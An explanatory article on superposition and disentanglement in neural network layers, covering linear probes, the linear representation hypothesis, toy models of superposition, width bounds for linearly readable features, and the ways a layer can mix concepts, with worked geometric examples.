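# Superposition and disentanglement across the layers of neural networks

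## Layers, activation vectors and linear probes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording of brain activity, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or a set of such lists. Researchers have repeatedly found that a concept such as "dog", "French" or "abnormal EEG" is often hard to pick out from the numbers of an early layer but easy to pick out from those of a later one.

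One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. On this account, early layers hold many features along overlapping directions, and later layers bring them closer to a disentangled form, in which each feature has a direction of its own. Researchers can measure how well a concept can be read from each layer without knowing what made it hard to read, and superposition is not the only possible cause. Both the measured pattern and the proposed explanation rest on a little geometry, most of which can be shown in two dimensions.

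### What a layer computes

In its simplest form a layer does two things to the numbers that come into it. First comes a linear map: every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant. Then each result goes through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols,

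h = ReLU(Ax + c),

where x is the input, A the table of weights and c the list of constants. Training sets A and c. Without the nonlinearity there would be little point in depth, since two linear maps in a row amount to a single linear map.

For example, a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs could have weights (1, −1) for its first output, weights (−1, 1) for its second, and constants of zero. The input (1, 0) gives the sums 1 and −1, which the ReLU turns into (1, 0). The input (1, 1) gives the sums 0 and 0, so the output is (0, 0).

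The list h is the layer's activation vector for that input. Each entry is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the number of entries is the layer's dimension. The representation is dense when most entries are nonzero for most inputs. Depth is the number of layers the input has passed through.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, arrange this a little differently. They cut the input into pieces and keep one vector for each piece. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe that vector as a residual stream: a running sum to which every layer adds its result. After layer L the vector is

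h_L = h_0 + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer L).

Each layer, counted this way, has two parts. The attention part moves information between the vectors of different pieces. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies a linear map, a nonlinearity and a second linear map to each piece's vector separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a concept can become easier to read in later layers without the stream losing other information.

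The first vector, h_0, represents different things in different models. In a language model, it represents a token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) and is that token's row in a large table. In a vision transformer, it represents a patch of the image, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and is computed by applying a linear map to the patch's 768 colour values. Jiang, Zhao and Lu (2024), in *Large Brain Model for Learning Generic Representations with Tremendous EEG Data*, used patches for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their transformer, LaBraM, cuts the signal from each electrode into one-second patches of 200 samples. Each patch passes through a few convolutions (small filters that slide along the signal), and the model then adds one learned vector for the patch's position in time and another for the electrode.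 REVE, another EEG transformer, applies a linear map to the raw signal instead, according to *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026).

In all these transformers, each small piece of the input starts as a vector that describes only that piece. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans. Similarly, the first vector for one second of EEG from one electrode cannot show that a rhythm has spread across the scalp.

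Convolutional networks, the older design for images, use a grid of positions instead of tokens, with a list of numbers at each position. The grid usually shrinks with depth while the lists grow. In ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, an early block produces 28 by 28 positions with 256 numbers each, and the last block produces 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 each.

### Directions and dot products

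Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and represents two features of a text, "is in French" and "mentions a dog". French adds to the activation vector along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the dog along (−0.8, 0.6). Both directions have length 1, and they stand at right angles. For a text with a French value of 2 and a dog value of 1,

h = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2).

Neither neuron's activation is 2 or 1. We can recover the French value by taking the dot product of h with the French direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results: 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2. The dot product with the dog direction is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1. Because the directions are at right angles, neither feature affects the reading of the other.

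Reading a single neuron's activation also means taking a dot product, with (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a neuron is just one of infinitely many possible directions. In this example, neither neuron is a good direction for reading the features. The second neuron's activation rises with both features. The first neuron's activation is exactly zero for a text with a French value of 4 and a dog value of 3, even though both features are strongly present. Anyone who inspected the neurons one by one would call them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features.

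The coordinate system can make neurons mixed even when the layer has not run out of room. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a similar example, in which two perpendicular directions are rotated by 45 degrees. The rotation mixes the neurons, but the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost.

In theory, features in a residual stream have no reason to line up with the coordinates. Every layer accesses the stream through linear maps, so, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream and adjusting those maps to match would leave the outputs unchanged. But *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

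### Linear separability and the linear probe

A dot product gives a number, and a yes-or-no concept needs a cutoff as well. A concept is linearly separable at a layer if there is a direction v and a constant b such that

v · h + b > 0 for every input that has the concept, and v · h + b ≤ 0 for every input that lacks it.

With two neurons the boundary between the groups is a straight line, and with more it is the flat equivalent in a higher dimension.

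The toy layer from earlier shows how a concept can fail this condition and then meet it one layer later. Let the concept be "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it, and the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) do not. No straight line separates the two pairs, because adding the conditions for the first pair gives v₁ + v₂ + 2b > 0, while adding those for the second gives v₁ + v₂ + 2b ≤ 0. But the layer leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and sends both of the other points to (0, 0), so the line h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 now separates the pairs. Overlapping directions did not cause the original difficulty, since the two inputs had perpendicular axes. The layer also made the concept easier to read even though it discarded the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

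In a real layer, v and b are not known in advance, so *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposes finding them by fitting. The method freezes the network, collects activation vectors from one layer for many labelled inputs, and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. For several classes, the probe computes softmax(Vh + b), where Vh + b gives one weighted sum per class and the softmax function turns these sums into probabilities. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at different places in the network, because no training signal flows back from the probe into the model. The fitting problem is convex, so a low score does not come from the search getting stuck in a poor local solution.

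For a concept with distinct classes the usual score is accuracy, the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly, preferably on inputs that played no part in the fitting. It needs a baseline beside it. If nine EEG recordings in ten are normal, a probe that always answers "normal" scores 90% and has found nothing. For a quantity, such as the latitude of a city, the usual score is R-squared:

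R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the true values).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. If latitudes have a variance of 400 and the probe's mean squared error is 100, R² is 0.75.

A high score can mislead when a probe has enough parameters to memorise its training labels. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image network that Alain and Bengio examined, hold a few million numbers per image, which is enough to allow this, so they gave each probe a random 1,000 of those numbers. Another safeguard is to train the probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its score reflects its own capacity rather than the structure of the layer.

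A linear probe may score poorly because the information is missing from the activations or because a flat boundary can't separate it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses work in which nonlinear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The example with French and dogs took for granted that an activation vector is a sum with one term per feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks are really like this:

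h(x) ≈ f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_d(x) w_d.

Here f_i(x) is the value of feature i for the input x, and w_i is its feature direction. The formula allows d, the number of features, to exceed the number of dimensions. Superposition occurs when d is larger and the values can still be recovered.

Much research on the insides of neural networks assumes the linear representation hypothesis, often without stating it, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes. Lee and colleagues think the usual wording is too loose to test. The weak version, that some features have linear directions, can't be refuted by a counterexample, because any feature without one can be counted among those the hypothesis doesn't cover. The strong version, that all features have linear directions, can be refuted and probably has been. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance,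 researchers found the days of the week arranged around a circle.

The circle also shows that a high probe score is not enough to establish the formula. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six. A probe for "Tuesday" may therefore score very well even though the days lie on a circle in two dimensions and do not have seven independent directions.

What Lee and colleagues recommend is a claim small enough to be wrong. Fix one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset; the feature is linearly represented there if some linear readout predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. (For a classifier, with an error counted as 1 and a correct answer as 0, that average is just 1 minus the accuracy.)

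Whether a probe succeeds can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a small transformer trained on move records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. On the same boards, probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth layer.

Even a probe accuracy of 99% shows only that the information can be read from the activation vector, not that the network uses it. Testing for use requires changing the vector along the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes to match.

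### The same concept at two depths

When a network decides whether a photograph contains a lion, all the information it needs is already in the pixels. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing cannot add information about the original input. A whole layer therefore never holds more information about the lion than the layer before it. A single token's vector can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. If a probe's success depended only on whether the information was present, probes on whole layers could never improve with depth.

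Linear probes become much more accurate at later layers. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes for the 1,000 object classes of the ImageNet photo collection at different depths of ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Some of that drop may reflect the longer activation vectors in later blocks, but the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks of equal width. Training had rewarded linear separability only at the end of the network, so the gradual improvement before it was a by-product. Language models are less regular, and their best layer for probing is often in the middle. In both kinds of network, though, a linear probe for a given concept often fails at an early layer and succeeds at a later one.

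## Superposition: storing more features than a layer has dimensions

A linear probe can fail at an early layer because the concept's direction overlaps with the directions of many other features. Some overlap is unavoidable once a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, since a space of m dimensions can fit at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the overlap may do little harm, because most features are absent from most inputs. A text about beekeeping is rarely also about tax law, so the features for these topics can overlap and seldom interfere with each other.

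Mathematicians working on compressed sensing had already studied a closely related problem, which is how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a short list of weighted sums. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, an activation vector is one of these short lists of weighted sums.

### Overlap and recovery

Shi and colleagues adopt the definition that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave. A set of features is in superposition at a layer if

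1. each feature's direction overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, meaning that w_i · w_j is not zero, and
2. a single decoder recovers every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε.

A decoder is any rule that estimates each feature's value from the activation vector h. A set of linear probes is one example. Prieto and colleagues call the superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover a feature to within a tolerance ε fixed in advance, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can.

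Superposition is defined by the directions that represent features, not by individual neurons. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their dot products, so it can't create or remove superposition. But a rotation can separate features that were mixed in the same neurons, as in the example with French and dogs. Finding polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't establish that a layer has superposition.

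Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron near the output of ResNet-50 that responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these examples and attributes them to the choice of coordinates. That explanation fits a residual stream better than it fits these neurons, because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its outputs is more than a change of labels. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this can push features to line up with neurons.

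Overlap between feature directions also does not prove that a layer has run out of dimensions. Two features in a layer with two neurons could have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is 0.8. The probe vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) would still recover both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. The layer also has room for two perpendicular directions, so the overlap is not necessary. The superposition hypothesis is interesting because it claims that a layer can have more recoverable features than dimensions.

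### Two features in one dimension

The smallest such case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features and a layer with a single number in it. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The directions are 1 and −1, so

h = f₁ − f₂.

If h is 1, only the first feature is active, and if h is −1, only the second is. If h is 0, either neither is active or both are, and h alone is not enough to determine which.

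A decoder with a ReLU estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It is right unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case it returns 0 where the true value is 1, so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). Therefore

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0 at p = 0.5, and the decoder is useless. It rises to 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

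The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. For p = 0.01, it returns 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is, an error of about a half in each case. Its R² is exactly 1/2 for every p. Sparsity doesn't help because the linear decoder errs whenever a single feature is active, while the ReLU decoder errs only when both are active at once.

This limit applies to probes that estimate a quantity. A yes-no probe only needs a cutoff, such as "h > 0.5", which classifies the first feature correctly except when both features are active. At p = 0.01 this rule is 99.99% accurate, compared with 99% for always answering "no". The same layer can therefore give a mediocre regression score and a nearly perfect classification score for the same feature.

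Storing both features gives a lower total expected error than storing only the first whenever p is below one half. If the layer stores only the first and the decoder always outputs 0 for the second, the error is p. If the layer stores both, the error is 2p². At p = 0.1, storing both reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02.

### Three features in a plane

With two dimensions, three directions can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

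w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Suppose that feature values are never negative and that the decoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and applies a ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value 2, then h = (2, 0) and the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the original feature values. The same holds for any single active feature, whatever its value.

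When two features are active at strength 1, the decoder finds the right features but at half their true values. For the first and second, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. This h points halfway between w₁ and w₂, and if at most two features are active, the only way to produce it is to set both of those to 1. A decoder that solves for the active features would therefore recover the correct values.

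When all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and h = (0, 0). An input with no active features gives the same vector, so no decoder can use h to tell the two inputs apart.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with d larger than m, the squared dot products between different directions satisfy

sum over i ≠ j of (w_i · w_j)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

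The proof uses the d × d matrix of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, since the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which has a minimum of d²/m, reached when m eigenvalues equal d/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves a minimum of d(d − m)/m for the off-diagonal entries.

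For five features in two dimensions, the minimum sum of squared dot products between different directions is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon reach this minimum. Each has a dot product of about 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two, so the squares add up to 1.5 per direction, or 7.5 for all five.

The error caused by overlap depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider uncorrelated features of equal variance and use that variance as the unit of error. For the pentagon, ignoring h and always predicting the average value gives an error of 5 units. A linear decoder that uses the feature directions as its probes gives an error of 7.5, which is worse than ignoring h. The best possible linear decoder has an error of d − m = 3, so its average R² is 2/5. In general, a linear decoder's average R² for such features cannot exceed m/d,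 which also gives the ceiling of 1/2 for two features in one dimension.

Larger layers have less interference, provided that few features are active. If a layer stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as the bound allows, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. With 20 other features active at strength 1 and overlaps of random sign, the interference in reading any one feature is about √20 × 0.03, or 0.13, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If all 10,000 features were active, the interference would be about 3.

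### The toy model of 2022

None of this shows that training would ever produce such an arrangement. Elhage and colleagues tested that in a network small enough for them to inspect every direction. They generated lists of d artificial features, each of which was zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list f into m numbers and tried to restore it:

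h = Wf, and the estimate of f is ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. The decoder reuses them and adds a constant b for each feature. Training minimised each feature's squared error, weighted by an importance that the researchers chose. For comparison, they also trained the same network without the ReLU.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The network without a ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. The network with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but it began to store more than five as the features became sparser. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, usually in antipodal pairs, where two features point in exactly opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂.

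The loss explains why training favors opposite directions. When features are very sparse, nearly every nonzero input has just one active feature. A negative dot product then adds nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes it from the estimate of the inactive feature. A slightly negative b can make a small positive dot product harmless too. This also shrinks the real signal a little, but longer feature directions can offset that.

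Elhage and colleagues returned to two features and one dimension to see how the change happens, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, training dropped the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because the exact losses of the candidate solutions cross there, and the best solution changes abruptly, which they call a phase change. In a comment that Shi and colleagues describe, Tom McGrath calculated the exact losses for a version without the bias b and found that, when both features are important and not very sparse, both can also end up with a weight of about 0.71, so that the layer stores only their sum.

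With more features, the directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets,

D_i = |w_i|² / (sum over all j of (ŵ_i · w_j)²),

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all others gets 1, and one in an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which belong to tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms. When five features shared two dimensions and each was active 5% of the time, they formed a pentagon. Making one of the five much rarer eventually collapsed it into two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature dropped.

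Elhage and colleagues thought that these shapes were probably at least partly specific to their model, and later work supports that caution. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies the same quantity, called capacity there, in a toy model with a quadratic activation. According to Shi and colleagues, large blocks of features share dimensions in that model instead of forming small shapes. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, and sharing helps in that model only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is 1 on one input in a hundred and otherwise 0 has a kurtosis of 98. The geometry differs between the two models, but sparsity favours sharing in both.

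The toy model has a single hidden layer, so it can't show how superposition varies with depth. Its input also already contains the features, whereas a deep network has to compute most of its features.

### How wide a layer must be

Real layers have far more than five features to store, and the width they need depends on how the features' values are read. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often conflate. Linear representation means that h is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with h recovers each feature's value. They ask how many dimensions each requires if at most k of the d features are active at once.

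Without the second requirement, classical compressed sensing gives the answer. The decoder considers every combination of feature values that would produce h and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, and random ones will do, this recovers all the values exactly in about

m ≈ k log(d/k)

dimensions. But the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for every input, which no single layer does.

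If each value has to come from one fixed dot product, Garg and colleagues prove that about

m ≈ k² log d

dimensions are enough. The square comes from the worst case. Up to k active features interfere with each reading, and their contributions might all have the same sign. To keep the total error below ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. Random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by 1/√m, so m has to be around k²/ε², and the logarithm covers the need for this to hold for every pair of features.

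Garg and colleagues also prove that no design can do much better. A probe vector need not point along its own feature's direction, as the example with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) shows, so the proof can't rest on the overlap between crowded feature directions. It uses the table of dot products between probe vectors and feature directions, which must have numbers close to 1 on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere for accurate reading. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table like this, built from only m dimensions, must have a large entry off the diagonal. Applying the theorem to every large enough part of the table, and combining it with a result from graph theory, shows that some probe picks up many other features strongly enough for their interference to add up. This gives a lower limit on m of about (k²/log k) × log(d/k).

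Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 1,400 dimensions for linear reading and 115 for sparse recovery when 10 of a million features are active at once. With 100 active, they give about 138,000 and 920. No model discussed so far has a residual stream as wide as 138,000 dimensions, but 920 would fit in a small model's. So a layer may hold features that a linear probe can't read accurately.

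In both cases the number of features enters only through a logarithm, so even linear reading allows d to grow exponentially with m. This is consistent with the ceiling of m/d on the average R², which measures error differently: a probe can reliably detect a rare feature and still have a low R². For example, a feature that is 1 on one input in a thousand and 0 otherwise has a variance of about 0.001. A probe that is never off by more than 0.1 can separate the two values perfectly with a cutoff at 0.5. Its mean squared error could still be as high as 0.01, ten times the variance, which would make R² strongly negative.

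Garg and colleagues show that giving each probe a constant and a nonlinearity does not significantly increase the number of features that fit. However, their limit covers every combination of k features, including those whose interference all adds in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) requires only that interference stay within a set budget with high probability. Contributions of random sign partly cancel, so k of them typically add up to √k times the size of one, compared with k times in the worst case.

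Trained toy models seem to follow the milder formula. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of which were active at once, and varied the width m. In narrow networks, training dropped some features even though all were statistically alike, but it always kept more than m. As the width grew, the share of features with a direction rose smoothly, reaching 100% at a width that scales as k log(d/k), where k is now the average number of active features. This is the compressed-sensing formula again, although the decoder is only a linear map followed by a ReLU. Above that width, the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/m.

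### Scaling laws and large language models

The 1/m rule offers a way to look for superposition in real networks. As language models grow, their loss (the prediction error that training minimises) falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is part of the reason.

In a version of the toy model where some features are more frequent than others, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step, controlled the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay left only the most frequent features with a direction. The loss then came from the features left out, and how fast it fell with width depended on how quickly frequency declined from common features to rare ones. The opposite rule, which pulls every feature direction towards length 1, gave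 nearly all features a direction, and the loss came from their overlaps. Squared overlaps between many directions in m dimensions are around 1/m, so doubling the width halved the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's head, the final table that turns the last activation vector into a score for every token. This table can have more than 50,000 rows, but each row has at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The toy model predicts that the loss also falls as 1/m, a power of 1. After subtracting a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on size, they found a power of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a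 power of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, whose scaling other researchers had measured.

The match is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The head has at least ten times as many rows as dimensions, so its rows must overlap, and random directions would also have mean squared overlaps of 1/m. Tokens are at best a small part of what a model represents. The models in each family also get deeper as they get wider, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate to the loss from the crowded head. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one reading of the head but don't establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The head also comes after the last layer, so overlaps between its rows can't show whether early layers are more crowded than late ones.

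### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

Researchers first proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which remain its most familiar sign. But these neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues studied small networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. At the random starting point of training, some features happen to align with the same neuron. A training rule that favours sparse activations, or noise in the activations, can then keep them there. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the mathematical result that a constant fraction of features collide in this way, even when neurons outnumber features.

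A rough calculation shows how common this could be. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 37 neurons would be unused and about 26 would be polysemantic, with two or more features each.

Patterns that look like superposition can have other causes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so may lead a network to store features redundantly across several neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to a measurement flaw, since a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to a single word form with several meanings.

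To show that a layer uses superposition, one would have to count the features a decoder can recover from it and find that they outnumber its dimensions. This is easy in a toy model, where the features are known. Researchers studying a trained network have to find the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, so the accuracy of the count depends on the method they use.

### Correlated features that help each other

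The calculations so far have mostly treated features as independent and interference as noise, but real features come in groups. Elhage and colleagues put some correlated features in their toy model and found that training placed them at right angles if there was room and close together if there wasn't. With still less room, the network stored only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove the interference.

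Interference between correlated features can be useful. Suppose that two features always occur together at strength 1 and that a layer has one dimension for them. If both have weight 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, the layer's activation is h = 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41. A linear decoder is enough to recover either feature, since multiplying h by the same weight gives 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1, the correct value. Half of that value comes from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference.

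Prieto and colleagues looked for this effect in text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing function words. They turned each stretch of text into a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words it contained, and trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million such lists. Each feature was the presence of one word, so they knew every feature and its direction, while the correlations between features came from real text.

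With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning or type, such as sports terms, verbs and proper names, had directions that clustered. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions, but weight decay brought them back. Weight decay favours storing only the m main patterns of correlation because the squared weights then add up to m, whereas giving d features separate directions of length about 1, with a ReLU to filter the interference, requires squared weights that add up to about d.

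In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they analysed the word counts without a network, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same texts. "Christmas" lay near "December", so when "December" was present, the estimate for "Christmas" rose, usually correctly. Weekdays form a similar circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. An account in which features are arranged only to avoid interfering with each other does not predict such shapes.

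In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental when features share space only because they rarely occur together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when the arrangement reflects a relation between the features. In their example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane of a three-dimensional space, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. A method that returned five separate directions would find every feature but would not show which ones belong together.

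Even useful overlap between features can depend on the number of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial features whose correlations were circular, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own direction and the features no longer formed a circle.

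## Five ways a layer can mix concepts

When a linear probe fails, or a neuron responds to unrelated things, researchers often say that the layer mixes or entangles concepts. At least five different conditions go by that name, and superposition is only one of them:

1. The features have perpendicular directions, but those directions don't line up with the neurons.
2. The features are in superposition.
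3. The layer holds everything needed to work out the concept, but the network hasn't computed it yet.
4. The information is still in the vectors of other tokens or patches.
5. The concept is correlated with another one in the data, and the probe may be reading the other one.

Several of these can hold in the same layer at once. Each has its own test, and every test can mislead.

### Rotated features

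In the example with French and dogs, both neurons responded to both features, but taking the dot product with each feature's direction still recovered that feature's value.

Training a network to classify does little to prevent its neurons from mixing concepts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a classifier with enough capacity recovers the variables behind its data only up to a linear map, unless further conditions hold. The final readout can undo any such map, so the loss is the same whether or not the neurons line up with the variables.

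The test is to compare a linear probe that can use every neuron with one that can use only a few. Shi and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to q neurons and then gradually lowered q. If the full probe detects two concepts accurately but no single neuron does, a rotation may be enough to give each concept its own coordinate.

A linear probe's success may also not be enough to show that a layer keeps concepts separate. The probe can undo any invertible linear map, including one that leaves the feature directions overlapping, so researchers also have to estimate the directions and check that their dot product is near zero. A full probe can also succeed by adding up weak correlates from many neurons when the concept has no direction of its own. Looking at examples isn't enough either, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs with the highest activations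 along a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron.

### A concept that the layer has not computed

The toy layer near the start made it possible to read XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course, calls XOR the simplest Boolean function that a single-layer network can't compute.

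If the four possible inputs are equally likely, XOR is true half the time whether x₁ is 0 or 1, and the same goes for x₂. XOR is therefore uncorrelated with either input, and the best linear estimate of it is the constant 1/2, with an R² of 0. A line can still classify three of the four inputs correctly, since x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 is wrong only for (1, 1). So 75% accuracy would be no evidence that the layer represents XOR.

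Now take a different hidden layer with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, take this solution from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The second is positive only when both inputs are 1, and subtracting twice its value cancels the first neuron's count of 2. The last column, a linear readout of h, equals XOR.

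The hidden layer has made other concepts harder to read. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) now give the same activation vector, so the best possible accuracy for x₁ falls from 100% to 75%. A residual stream could avoid this loss by keeping x₁ and x₂ alongside h.

One can identify a missing computation by checking that, at the same layer, linear probes read the ingredients (here x₁ and x₂) but only a nonlinear probe reads the concept. If a linear probe reads the concept at a later layer, the network has computed it in between. Training may not be responsible, because networks with random weights already make many functions of their inputs linearly readable, as Shi and colleagues note. For example, a dozen ReLU neurons with random weights and constants are usually enough to make XOR linearly readable. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a necessary baseline.

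### Information and access

For an input X, a concept Y and any function t, the data processing inequality can be written as

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the XOR example, the input reveals one bit about XOR, and so does the hidden layer. Mutual information is the same before and after, although a linear probe goes from useless to perfect. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) runs into the same limitation when comparing networks, since mutual information measures what a representation encodes and ignores how.

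Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does register the change. It depends on a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the true Y) that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is

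I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only normal distributions with a fixed variance and a mean that is a linear function of the input, usable information equals R² times the variance of Y, so the R² of a linear probe is a measure of usable information.

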